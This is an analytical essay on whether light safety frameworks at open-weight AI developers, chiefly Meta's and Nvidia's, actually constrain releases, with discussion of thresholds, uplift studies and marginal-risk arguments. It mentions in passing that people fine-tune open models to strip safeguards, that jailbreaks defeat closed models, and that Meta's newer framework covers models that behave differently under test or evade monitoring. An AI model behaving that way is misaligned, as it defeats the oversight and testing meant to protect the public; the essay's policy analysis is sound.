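# Defenses of light safety frameworks for open-weight AI developers

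## Open weights, safety frameworks and the charge against light ones

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and others have released such models. Some of these companies have also published safety frameworks, which are rules on what dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level. Some frameworks are light, meaning they restrict release only at a high level of danger and leave the judgment mostly to the company. Critics say these frameworks forbid almost nothing. Defenders reply that openness brings outside scrutiny and spreads power, that only the danger a release adds should count against it, and that stricter frameworks would favor companies that keep their models closed.

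### What publishing the weights does

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Sharma (2026) recounts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and put the weights online on July 27. Between those dates Kimi K3 was a closed model, which means that people could use it only through a service, where the developer or a host could monitor use and cut off access. The July 27 release made it an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware could run a private copy.

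Releasing a model's weights is less than open source in the usual sense, because most developers withhold the training data and code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and lists what the weights alone allow. It was written by staff at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models. A hospital can run the model on its own premises, so that patient data never leave the building. A small team can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, for a language that large companies neglect. Researchers can examine its internal computation, which some interpretability and alignment work requires and a paid service does not normally expose.

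Releasing the same files also takes control away from the developer. If a closed model turns out to help people attack computer networks, its developer can change the filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies keep working. The developer also cannot see what people do with those copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards.

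Closed models fail too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's refusals across many topics) in closed models from xAI and Google. Unlike open-weight developers, those companies can repair the flaws. The largest open-weight models also need so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the misuse risk at the frontier.

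The dispute arises because outsiders can study and adapt an open-weight model, while its developer can neither withdraw it nor monitor its use. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, attributes both the main benefits and the main risks of open weights to the fact that anyone can inspect and alter them. An open-weight developer cannot do most of what a closed developer can do after release, so its safety framework depends almost entirely on the decision to release.

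### Frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The evaluation nonprofit METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how they typically work. The company names threat scenarios, which are ways someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe, such as an amateur building a known biological weapon with the model's help. It then sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the framework requires some action. The company tests its models against these thresholds, and if a model reaches one, it adds safeguards or, if it can't, withholds the model.

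The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 turned a practice of a few companies into an industry norm. The British and South Korean governments announced there that sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had agreed to voluntary commitments. Four more companies joined later. The text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to state in it the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

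That last promise is substantive as written, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may revise their approach if they publicly explain why. The commitments cover securing *unreleased* weights against theft but contain no rule about publishing weights on purpose. A company can therefore release the weights of a powerful model and still keep every Seoul promise, provided it judges the risk to be below the threshold it set.

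Meta responded with its Frontier AI Framework. In April 2026 it released a successor, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers open releases, controlled access and closed models, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Because the law enforces whatever thresholds a company sets for itself, the content of those thresholds matters more.

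### Which open-weight developers have one

The table covers companies that have published the weights of at least some models. It draws on METR's two surveys, both current as of December 2025, and on the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The index grades nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. METR's second survey, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the companies that promised a framework at Seoul and had not delivered one.

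| Developer | Its own published framework | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework; Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Future of Life Institute |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Future of Life Institute |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Future of Life Institute |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | METR |
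| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | METR |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | METR |
| IBM | None for severe risks; a summary of its existing governance practices | METR |
| Mistral | None found, despite the Seoul promise | Future of Life Institute |
| Z.ai | None found, despite the Seoul promise | Future of Life Institute |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | None found; both signed a Chinese set of general safety commitments | Future of Life Institute |
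| MiniMax, 01.AI, Technology Innovation Institute | None found, despite the Seoul promise | METR |

Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, is neither among the twenty Seoul companies nor on METR's list of published frameworks.

Z.ai's staff helped to write the framework by Tse and colleagues in November 2026, but its stated purpose is to offer protocols to developers and the open-weight community, which is different from a company's promise about its own next model. Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of weights, released its Muse Spark model in 2026 as a proprietary product, which *Life After Llama* called a significant loss for developers who had built on the open Llama models. Meta's framework is still the natural test case because the company wrote it when its strategy was open release. But the companies with frameworks now keep much of their most advanced work in closed services,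 and several of the leading publishers of weights have no framework.

### The charge

The charge is that a light framework rules out nothing its developer would otherwise have done. If a company would release the same models on the same dates with the same safeguards whether or not it had the framework, the framework constrains nothing, however long and careful the document is.

A framework can be light in several ways. Its decisive threshold may be so high that no model the company expects to build will reach it. Critics cite Meta's threshold, which a model meets only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The company's staff may decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, without an outside check. Or the company may change the threshold when a model gets close to it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped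 pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached their limits. It concludes that the industry's frameworks "have weak teeth" and says that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

As that list of names shows, the complaint also applies to closed companies. It is more serious for open-weight developers because they cannot correct a mistake after release, whereas a closed developer with a careless threshold may still notice abuse and shut it off. Tse and colleagues therefore conclude that the capability levels that trigger action before release should be more conservative for open weights than for closed models. A light framework at an open-weight company conflicts with that recommendation.

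The charge against light frameworks is different from the cruder charge that these companies are reckless. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's survey had listed no published framework of Z.ai's own. A company can therefore be cautious without a framework, and a cautious act by a company that has one does not show that the framework caused it. Since nobody can observe what the same company would have done without its framework, the evidence has to be indirect. It could be either wording that would forbid a release the company had reason to want, or a release that the company changed because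 of a rule.

### The letter of July 2026

The broadest recent defense of open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated July 24, 2026. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Nvidia and Microsoft led the letter a week after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and some policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Meta and Palantir signed at the start, Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organizations before closing the list. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that developers cannot revoke or update weights once they are released.

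Many signatories stand to gain. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model that people run increases demand for them. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that Nvidia also benefits if many companies train and run models, because none may then grow strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face, another signatory, runs a platform for sharing models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* concludes that the industry is dividing along economic lines. That fits Nvidia and Anthropic well but OpenAI and Google poorly, since both signed despite earning their AI revenue mainly from closed models. These interests are a reason to check the signatories' arguments, but they don't settle whether the arguments are right.

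The signatories concede the central risk, which is that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that open weights let startups and public institutions build on a strong model without paying to train one, lower prices through competition, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They also argue that open weights improve safety. Attackers already use advanced AI, they say, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Closed models can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights allow a broad community to find flaws and develop safeguards.

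The signatories oppose a ban and ask the government to widen access to computing power, fund shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They do not discuss companies' safety frameworks, and use the word "frameworks" only for evaluation tools and for legal and commercial rules. The closest they come is calling for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means harms that have already happened, the call is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which companies assess risks before deployment, and even harder to reconcile with the concession that nobody can recall the weights. If it includes harms that testers demonstrate in advance, a strict framework could satisfy it.

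### What would answer the charge

Defenders can answer the charge by showing that a framework does constrain its developer. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) offers a possible example. Before mitigation, the model reached the "high risk" threshold of the company's framework. Meta added several layers of safeguards, judged that they reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model in July 2026. This is the right kind of evidence, but Meta might have added the safeguards even without the framework. Muse Spark also began as a proprietary model, so Meta could use guardrails in its products and monitor live traffic, neither of which applies to downloaded weights.

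A defender may instead accept that the framework is loose and argue that it doesn't need to be tighter, because the release adds little to the danger that already exists. The British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. If results were similar for every serious danger, even a strict framework might have allowed the weights to be released. The assessment was preliminary and covered one field, so it supports the argument for Kimi K3's hacking ability but not for biology or for the next model.

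Developers could also answer the charge by arguing that outside constraints make a company's own rules hardly matter. Chinese policy may be moving toward such constraints. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging approach in which developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. A review with the power to stop a release would serve the same purpose as a company's framework. It is less clear how much of the review would concern catastrophic risks, since Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese regulators were still focused mainly on information security and political content.

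A reply that does none of these things does not answer the charge. One example is the claim in the letter that open weights spare startups the cost of training a model. That may well be true, but it would be equally true if every open-weight developer had a strict framework and the models in question had passed it. The claim bears on the charge only if a tighter framework would have blocked or delayed those same models, and if the benefits lost would have outweighed the danger averted. With that premise, the economic case becomes an argument that no tighter constraint is needed, and it then requires evidence about particular releases and particular dangers. Tse and colleagues list the benefits of openness at length and plainly believe in them, but they also write that these benefits do not by themselves settle whether a developer should release a given frontier model's weights.

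## The texts: what the frameworks forbid and permit

The most direct defense of a light framework is that, read closely, it does forbid things. Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, which contains the "uniquely enable" threshold, on February 3, 2025. Fourteen months later, Meta replaced it with a longer text whose rules differ in ways that matter for open weights.

### Three levels of risk

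Version 1.1 sorts models into three levels of risk and assigns an action to each. The lowest level, moderate, covers models that give no significant uplift, meaning that a person attempting one of the listed threat scenarios would do little better with the model than with other available means. The action for these models is "Release", and Meta chooses any safeguards based on its test results and the kind of release it plans.

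Meta classes a model as high-risk if it provides significant uplift but does not enable anyone to carry out a whole threat scenario. It explains significant uplift as significantly better performance on "key capabilities or tasks needed to produce a catastrophic outcome". The action for high-risk models is "Do not release". Meta limits access to a core research team and adds safeguards until the risk is moderate, and may then release the model.

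Meta classifies a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment. According to the appendix, a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The required action is "Stop development", but the stop may be temporary. Meta first tries to add safeguards and checks whether any other barrier remains between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. For example, a group that can follow a laboratory protocol might still be unable to get the materials. If there is such a barrier, Meta adds it to the framework as another threat scenario and tests again, and the model can then drop to high. Otherwise, development stays stopped until Meta finds adequate safeguards.

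In version 1.1, the levels apply to only six disastrous outcomes. Three involve computers: an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network, automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud that causes widespread economic damage. The other three involve chemical and biological weapons, ranging from known agents in the hands of people with little skill to new biological agents built by experts.

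Meta included an outcome on this list only if it met four criteria. It had to be plausible, meaning Meta could trace a causal path to it and simulate part of that path in a test. It had to be catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. The harm had to be immediate, or impossible to remedy once begun. And the outcome had to be "net new", meaning nobody can currently bring it about at the described scale, with the described actors or for the described cost, using "existing tools and resources". An attack that is already feasible on those terms falls outside the framework, however severe. Meta also reserved the right to drop outcomes that stop meeting the criteria, so the list can shrink as widely available tools improve.

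Whether Meta may release a model therefore depends on whether the uplift is "significant", and Meta gave no numerical threshold for that. It explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough for definitive metrics. Experts, including outsiders "where appropriate", assess the uplift, and senior managers approve the assessment. A leadership team, whose members Meta did not identify, then approves the release or asks for more tests or safeguards, and no outside body can block a release.

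For models below the critical level, Meta promised to consider both risks and benefits in deciding "how to develop and release" them. These include high-risk models, but the promise probably doesn't let Meta release one because its benefits are large. Meta also stated, without any exception for benefits, that it will not release a model externally while it rates the model high. Benefits can still affect the rating, because the managers who decide whether uplift is significant know what the company would lose if they rated the model high.

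### The case that version 1.1 binds

In Meta's framework, the phrase "uniquely enable" determines when Meta must stop *developing* a model. The threshold for withholding a model is lower. Significant uplift is enough, even if the model could not take anyone through a threat scenario from start to finish. The defense is therefore better than the usual complaint about "uniquely enable" suggests, since critics who quote the phrase as the condition for keeping weights private are citing the condition for stopping development.

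One early commenter called Meta's framework a meaningfully stronger commitment against deploying dangerous models than expected. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) is mostly critical, but it welcomes Meta's acknowledgment that some models may be too dangerous to release, a concession from a company campaigning for open-source AI. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. METR lists only six of them, including Meta, as having both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment and development.

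Ratings of the documents give the defense some further support. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave Meta 33% for risk identification, the highest score among five companies. Anthropic received 28% and xAI 5%. Within that category, however, Meta got only 13% for classifying known risks and 0% for explaining which risks it had left out. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied a more demanding standard to twelve companies, using 65 criteria derived partly from practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%, so a high rank among these companies is weak evidence that a framework constrains its developer.

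A rule can also change nothing because it forbids only what a company would have avoided anyway. Under version 1.1, Meta's leaders must withhold a model only if they decide that it gives significant help toward, say, a biological weapon. Few companies would publish weights after deciding that, with or without a framework. The rule would constrain Meta more if it specified what evidence obliges its leaders to reach that conclusion, but Meta concedes in the footnote on uplift that it could not yet do so.

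A defender can reply that even a vague rule constrains managers. To publish a worrying model, they would have to find that its uplift was insignificant, and colleagues could dispute the finding. Now that California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, an indefensible finding might also carry legal risk. So the rule does make a bad decision harder, but how much harder depends on whether anyone besides the decision-makers can see the evidence.

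Meta's announcement of the framework, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), offered a different defense. It argued that open-source AI widens access to expensive technology and is essential to American leadership, and that a "balanced approach to risk assessment" helps the United States compete. Like the economic claims in the July 2026 letter, these are reasons to want a permissive threshold, but they do not show that Meta's threshold forbids anything.

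### Criticisms of the wording

The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack if another model would enable it too, or if a few human experts could manage it alone. Under Meta's appendix, a scenario that could occur without "this particular model" does not count. One comparable model elsewhere may therefore be enough to keep Meta's from ever being considered critical.

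The Center also objected that a model must possess *all* the capabilities a threat requires, so help with one important step would not count. This is true of the critical level, where Meta first tests for the full set of enabling capabilities and tests the whole scenario only if the model has them. But a significant improvement on key tasks can be enough for a high rating. The weakness at that level is in the procedure, because Meta wrote that the closer study separating high from moderate "may include" an uplift study, so it could rate a model moderate without running one.

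Critics also complain that Meta can narrow the deployment it proposes. If a model would be unacceptably dangerous as a download, Meta could propose to offer it only through a filtered service, judge the risk mitigated there, and continue developing it. This weakens the promise to stop development, but it doesn't help Meta publish the weights, because the loophole requires keeping them private.

The early commenter who praised the framework also doubted that high and critical were different levels. Attackers have already made biological weapons, as the anthrax attacks showed, so making one is not new, though making one more cheaply can be. But any model that provides uplift makes some part of the work cheaper or faster, so it "uniquely enables" the attack for someone who previously couldn't afford it. By this argument, every high-risk model that helps with an attack people can already carry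 out is also critical.

Meta could answer that it fixed the scenarios in advance. If a scenario concerns a small group with moderate skill, the high level covers a model that helps the group a good deal without enabling it to carry out the scenario. This answer is weaker for the computer scenarios, where Meta defined the cost limit only as "significantly less" than the cost of black-market services. Meta bars release at both levels, so the confusion affects when it stops development but not whether it releases the weights.

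The criticism of the baseline does apply to Meta's rule. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have only "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". If a rival has already published a capable model, Meta's model has to improve on it before the study shows any uplift. The rule therefore becomes weaker whenever another company, even one with no framework, releases a more dangerous model. The definition of a covered model has a similar gap. Meta's statement of scope covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its appendix covers only models that "exceed" them. Under the narrower definition, a developer that stays slightly behind the frontier never has to apply its framework.

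### What version 2 changed

Version 2 is Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, which Meta called "significantly updated and more rigorous". The main rules compare as follows.

| | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for high | Model provides significant uplift toward a threat scenario | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
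| Action at high | Do not release; reduce risk to moderate | Deploy only with validated safeguards that reduce risk to moderate or lower |
| Condition for critical | Model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | The same, or continued development could itself substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| Action at critical | Stop development until Meta finds adequate safeguards | Develop with mitigations, if risks are "within acceptable levels" |
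| Meaning of "net new" | Existing tools cannot produce the outcome | Existing tools cannot produce the outcome without general-purpose AI |
| Dangers covered | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |

A model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor in a given outcome". Meta lists the replacement of "uniquely enable" with this standard as the first of its key changes. The change is large for decisions about development, because Meta can now rate a model critical on the grounds that someone might steal the weights, or because of what the model might do inside the company before any release. It is smaller for decisions about publishing weights, since significant uplift was already enough to bar release. The word "could" may matter more, because version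 1.1 required Meta to find that a model *provides* uplift, while version 2 requires only the possibility.

Version 2 is looser at the critical level. Under version 1.1, Meta had to pause as soon as a model appeared to reach that level, and investigate during the pause. Version 2 has no automatic pause, and its table requires only that risks be "acceptable" for development to continue. The accompanying text is stricter and requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta follows the stricter wording, the practical difference is modest, because version 1.1 also let development resume once Meta found adequate safeguards. Even so, Meta has dropped a plain promise to stop. At the high level, the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is mostly a change of label, because the earlier rule already allowed release after mitigation.

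The most important addition for open weights concerns retraining. In version 1.1, Meta promised in general terms to consider how people might enhance a model after release. In version 2, Meta commits to testing an open-weight model's safeguards against adversaries who can change its behavior through further training, and to training the model on dangerous subjects itself to find the upper limit of what the model can do.

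Together, these provisions offer a better answer to the charge than anything else in either version. Meta may publish a high-risk model's weights only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and those safeguards must withstand realistic attacks, which for open weights include retraining. People routinely remove safeguards from open-weight models, so version 2, read literally, forbids Meta from publishing the weights of any high-risk model until someone invents safeguards that survive retraining.

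Meta promises to "consider" adversaries who retrain a model, but it doesn't state how well safeguards must hold up against them. It gives an illustrative threshold for biology, based on BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses questions relevant to biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use and 40% of the time under typical adversarial attacks. It could therefore give unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the questions under attack and still pass. Meta writes that it may require a higher rate where the deployment increases the risk, as an open release surely would, but it doesn't commit to a higher number.

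The cybersecurity rules are more exact. Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a hidden string of text by breaking into a single weakly defended machine or solving a self-contained puzzle. It measures pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so a model that succeeds on only about 13% of attempts reaches a pass@10 of 75%.

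A model that stays below 75% in every category of challenge remains rated moderate-risk. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally high-risk, and Meta may not deploy it as planned until harder tests are complete. In one of these tests, the model has to break into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm, and in another it has to write working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. Success on either, for example, would make the high rating final.

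Version 1.1 lacked this. An outsider who had the scores could tell whether Meta had followed its own rule, and a manager who wanted to ship the model would have to dispute a number. The 75% figure triggers more testing and does not by itself prohibit anything for long, but a sensitive trigger makes it harder to miss a dangerous model for lack of testing. Meta also relaxed its assumption about the target network, from state-of-the-art defenses in version 1.1 to defenses typical of that kind of network in version 2, but it added a requirement of large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

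Version 2 also addresses the Center for AI Policy's complaint that the first framework dealt only with misuse by people. It adds loss of control, which covers models that behave differently under test or evade monitoring. For biology, Meta still relies on experts to judge whether its evaluations show a material increase in risk, and it has no equivalent of the 75% rule.

Version 2 makes more of the reasoning public. Meta promises a preparedness report for each closed or open frontier release, such as its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, with test results, safeguards and the rationale for deployment. Meta may redact trade secrets, and it has to publish the report "in a timely manner" rather than before release. For open weights, criticism a month after release comes too late. In October 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* announced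 the release of the weights together with a model card, and promised the full evaluation report "soon". The same announcement refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so version 2 may already have a successor or at least a new name.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, judge what risk remains after mitigation and approve deployment. Naming these two officers makes it clearer whom to blame, but both are inside the company. Employees can report breaches anonymously to an internal governance team and to the same two officers.

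### Nvidia's framework

Nvidia, which also publishes open models, built its framework on a general method for scoring product risks. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) first rates every model from 1 to 5 according to its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A frontier model gets a 5, and an independent committee must then approve a detailed assessment. The paper's example of such a committee is Nvidia's own AI ethics committee.

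In the detailed assessment, staff score each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4 and each other term from 0.5 to 2, so the result lies between 1 and 64. Hazards that are hard to detect or predict score higher. The formula does not include the number of people harmed.

Nvidia's risk teams may intervene in launch decisions and can pause development, but its framework sets no score at which they must do so or at which release is forbidden. METR accordingly lists Nvidia as having conditions for halting development, but not as having capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment. Nvidia said it had no frontier models in development when it wrote the framework.

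The sample assessment shows that the method suits open weights poorly. A disinformation hazard starts at 49 (a value the formula cannot produce) and falls to 5 after Nvidia blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and watermarks the output. Anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the first two measures. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that developers have fewer ways to reduce risk when people can download a model, but they do not set a stricter standard for such models. The charge applies more to this framework than to either of Meta's, because Nvidia's committee could approve the release of any model, whatever its score, without breaking a written rule.

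### A model that matches one already available

A hypothetical case illustrates the baseline problem. Suppose a company with no framework has published the weights of model A. In a trial, small groups with moderate skill complete a dangerous laboratory procedure 5% of the time with textbooks and the internet, and 30% of the time if they also have model A. Meta then builds model B, which is more capable than its earlier models and also raises the success rate to 30%. Does Meta's framework allow it to publish B's weights?

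Version 1.1 might not apply to B, which matches the most dangerous available model but does not exceed it. If it does apply, an uplift study of the kind Meta defined would give the control group access to A. Both groups would succeed 30% of the time, so the measured uplift would be zero and B would be rated moderate. B could not be rated critical, because people could already carry out the threat scenario with A. Meta could also argue that the outcome is no longer "net new", since A is now among the existing tools. In each case, the framework would prescribe "Release".

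Defenders can argue from marginal risk that this result is correct, because B adds nothing to the danger that A created. That may be a good reason to release B, but a defender who relies on it concedes that version 1.1 imposes no limit in this case.

Under version 2, B is in scope because it is more capable than Meta's existing models in a dangerous field. The outcome stays on the list, since Meta now asks whether people could bring it about without general-purpose AI. Groups with B succeed six times as often as groups with only textbooks and the internet. If that makes B a material factor in any attack that uses it, B is high-risk, and Meta may publish the weights only with safeguards that withstand retraining.

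But Meta left its definition of an uplift study unchanged. In such a study, the control group would still have model A and the study would still show no uplift. Meta could cite that result as evidence that model B does not contribute substantially.

 

The document better supports the reading that makes B high-risk. The rule is in the table of thresholds, while an uplift study is only one kind of evidence that Meta may collect. Meta also plans, where possible, to compare biology results with the performance of human experts, and A's existence doesn't affect that comparison. The argument for the other reading is that a factor might be "material" only if removing it would change the outcome, and removing B would change little while A remains available.

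This dispute doesn't arise under the cybersecurity rules. If A and B both reached 75% on the simple challenges, Meta would have to rate B provisionally high, because the score depends on B alone. Other companies have also set a fixed baseline in their biology thresholds. METR quotes OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI. Meta could do much the same by removing "existing AI models" from its definition of an uplift study.

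## The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what exists without it. People argue from marginal risk when they would let Meta publish model B because model A is already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the argument its standard form for open weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities or nonprofits, and a few worked at Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, which have an interest in open models. Kapoor and colleagues thought researchers disagreed about the dangers of open weights partly because those researchers were making different comparisons. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but anyone can find the same information on the internet.

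### Six steps for assessing a release

Under the method of Kapoor and colleagues, an analyst first specifies a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently. The analyst then establishes how much of the harm already occurs without open models, and what defenses against it already exist. Email filters, for instance, can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.

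The analyst looks for evidence of what open models add to the risk only in the fourth step. The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps using the same models. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how cheap they will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven, including those on biological weapons and cyberattacks, gave no evidence of marginal risk. The biological weapons study also left out the existing risk, the ease of defense and its own uncertainties. An incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, but it cannot show by itself that open models have made anyone less safe.

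They then examined two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had free tools and defenders could use AI to find and repair the same flaws. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image editing software had long made such pictures possible, but an open model can be fine-tuned on one person's photographs and then used by someone with no skill. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, and the images had already harmed real people.

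So the method does not automatically favor release. Kapoor and colleagues' favorable result on software flaws also depended on their explicit assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance toward attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought the balance may favor attackers, at least in the short term. Applying the 2024 result to a 2026 model therefore requires repeating the assessment.

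Kapoor and colleagues also wrote that their method is not a complete rule for release decisions. It provides no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits or against the downsides of not releasing a model. It covers known kinds of misuse, so it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. They left out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control.

### The American government's version

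In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, based its advice to President Biden on marginal risk. NTIA received 332 public comments for its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions on open weights were warranted, or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government leave weights unrestricted for the time being, gather evidence, and be ready to act.

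That recommendation favored open-weight developers, but NTIA wanted the government, not the developers, to choose indicators of danger and set a threshold for each in advance. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights become public, with the results published as far as possible. A company that adopted the same measures in its own framework would have a fairly strict one.

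NTIA's *AI Model Weights* defines a risk from open weights as marginal if it is greater than the risk from each of three alternatives: closed models, other technology such as search engines, and weights already published. The agency considered the last comparison most relevant to proposals to restrict release, because a restriction cannot remove models that people have already downloaded.

NTIA gave a limited reason for using marginal risk, which was to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It warned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist. The hypothetical defense of model B depends on the inference NTIA rejected.

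### The formula and its baseline

The comparison can be written as a formula:

added expected harm = (probability of harm with release − probability without it) × severity

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to fill in the formula above. Analysts divide a scenario into parameters and first use historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate each one for attackers who do not use language models. They then calculate how much the models add. The formula assumes that severity stays the same. If a model also lets attackers do more damage, analysts should multiply probability by severity both with and without the model, then take the difference.

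Marginal risk should be measured as an absolute increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If a company reports only that its model makes an attack "10% more likely", readers can't tell how large the absolute increase is.

Most of the disagreement is about the probability of harm if a model isn't released. Suppose a certain attack would kill 10,000 people, and its yearly probability is 0.4% if attackers have only web search, 0.6% if they also have closed models with safeguards, and 1.0% if they also have the existing open models. A company then publishes a new open model, and the probability rises to 1.1%.

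| Baseline | Probability at the baseline | Increase since the baseline | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.4% | 0.7 point | 70 |
| Closed models with safeguards | 0.6% | 0.5 point | 50 |
| Existing open models | 1.0% | 0.1 point | 10 |

All three rows describe the same model and the same attack. For a company that wants to know what its own decision changes, the right figure is 10 deaths. AI as a whole has added 70 deaths, mostly through other developers' models. That total matters to a government deciding whether AI has become too dangerous, but a defender can fairly object to attributing all of it to the latest release.

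The figure for closed models depends on how well their safeguards work. If attackers can easily get around them, that probability is higher and open weights add less risk. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warned against assuming that closed release is safe. They also suggested comparing an open release with a more restricted release of the same model. This may be the most useful comparison for a company that could offer its model through a service, because it shows how much risk the company would add by publishing the weights of a model it has already built.

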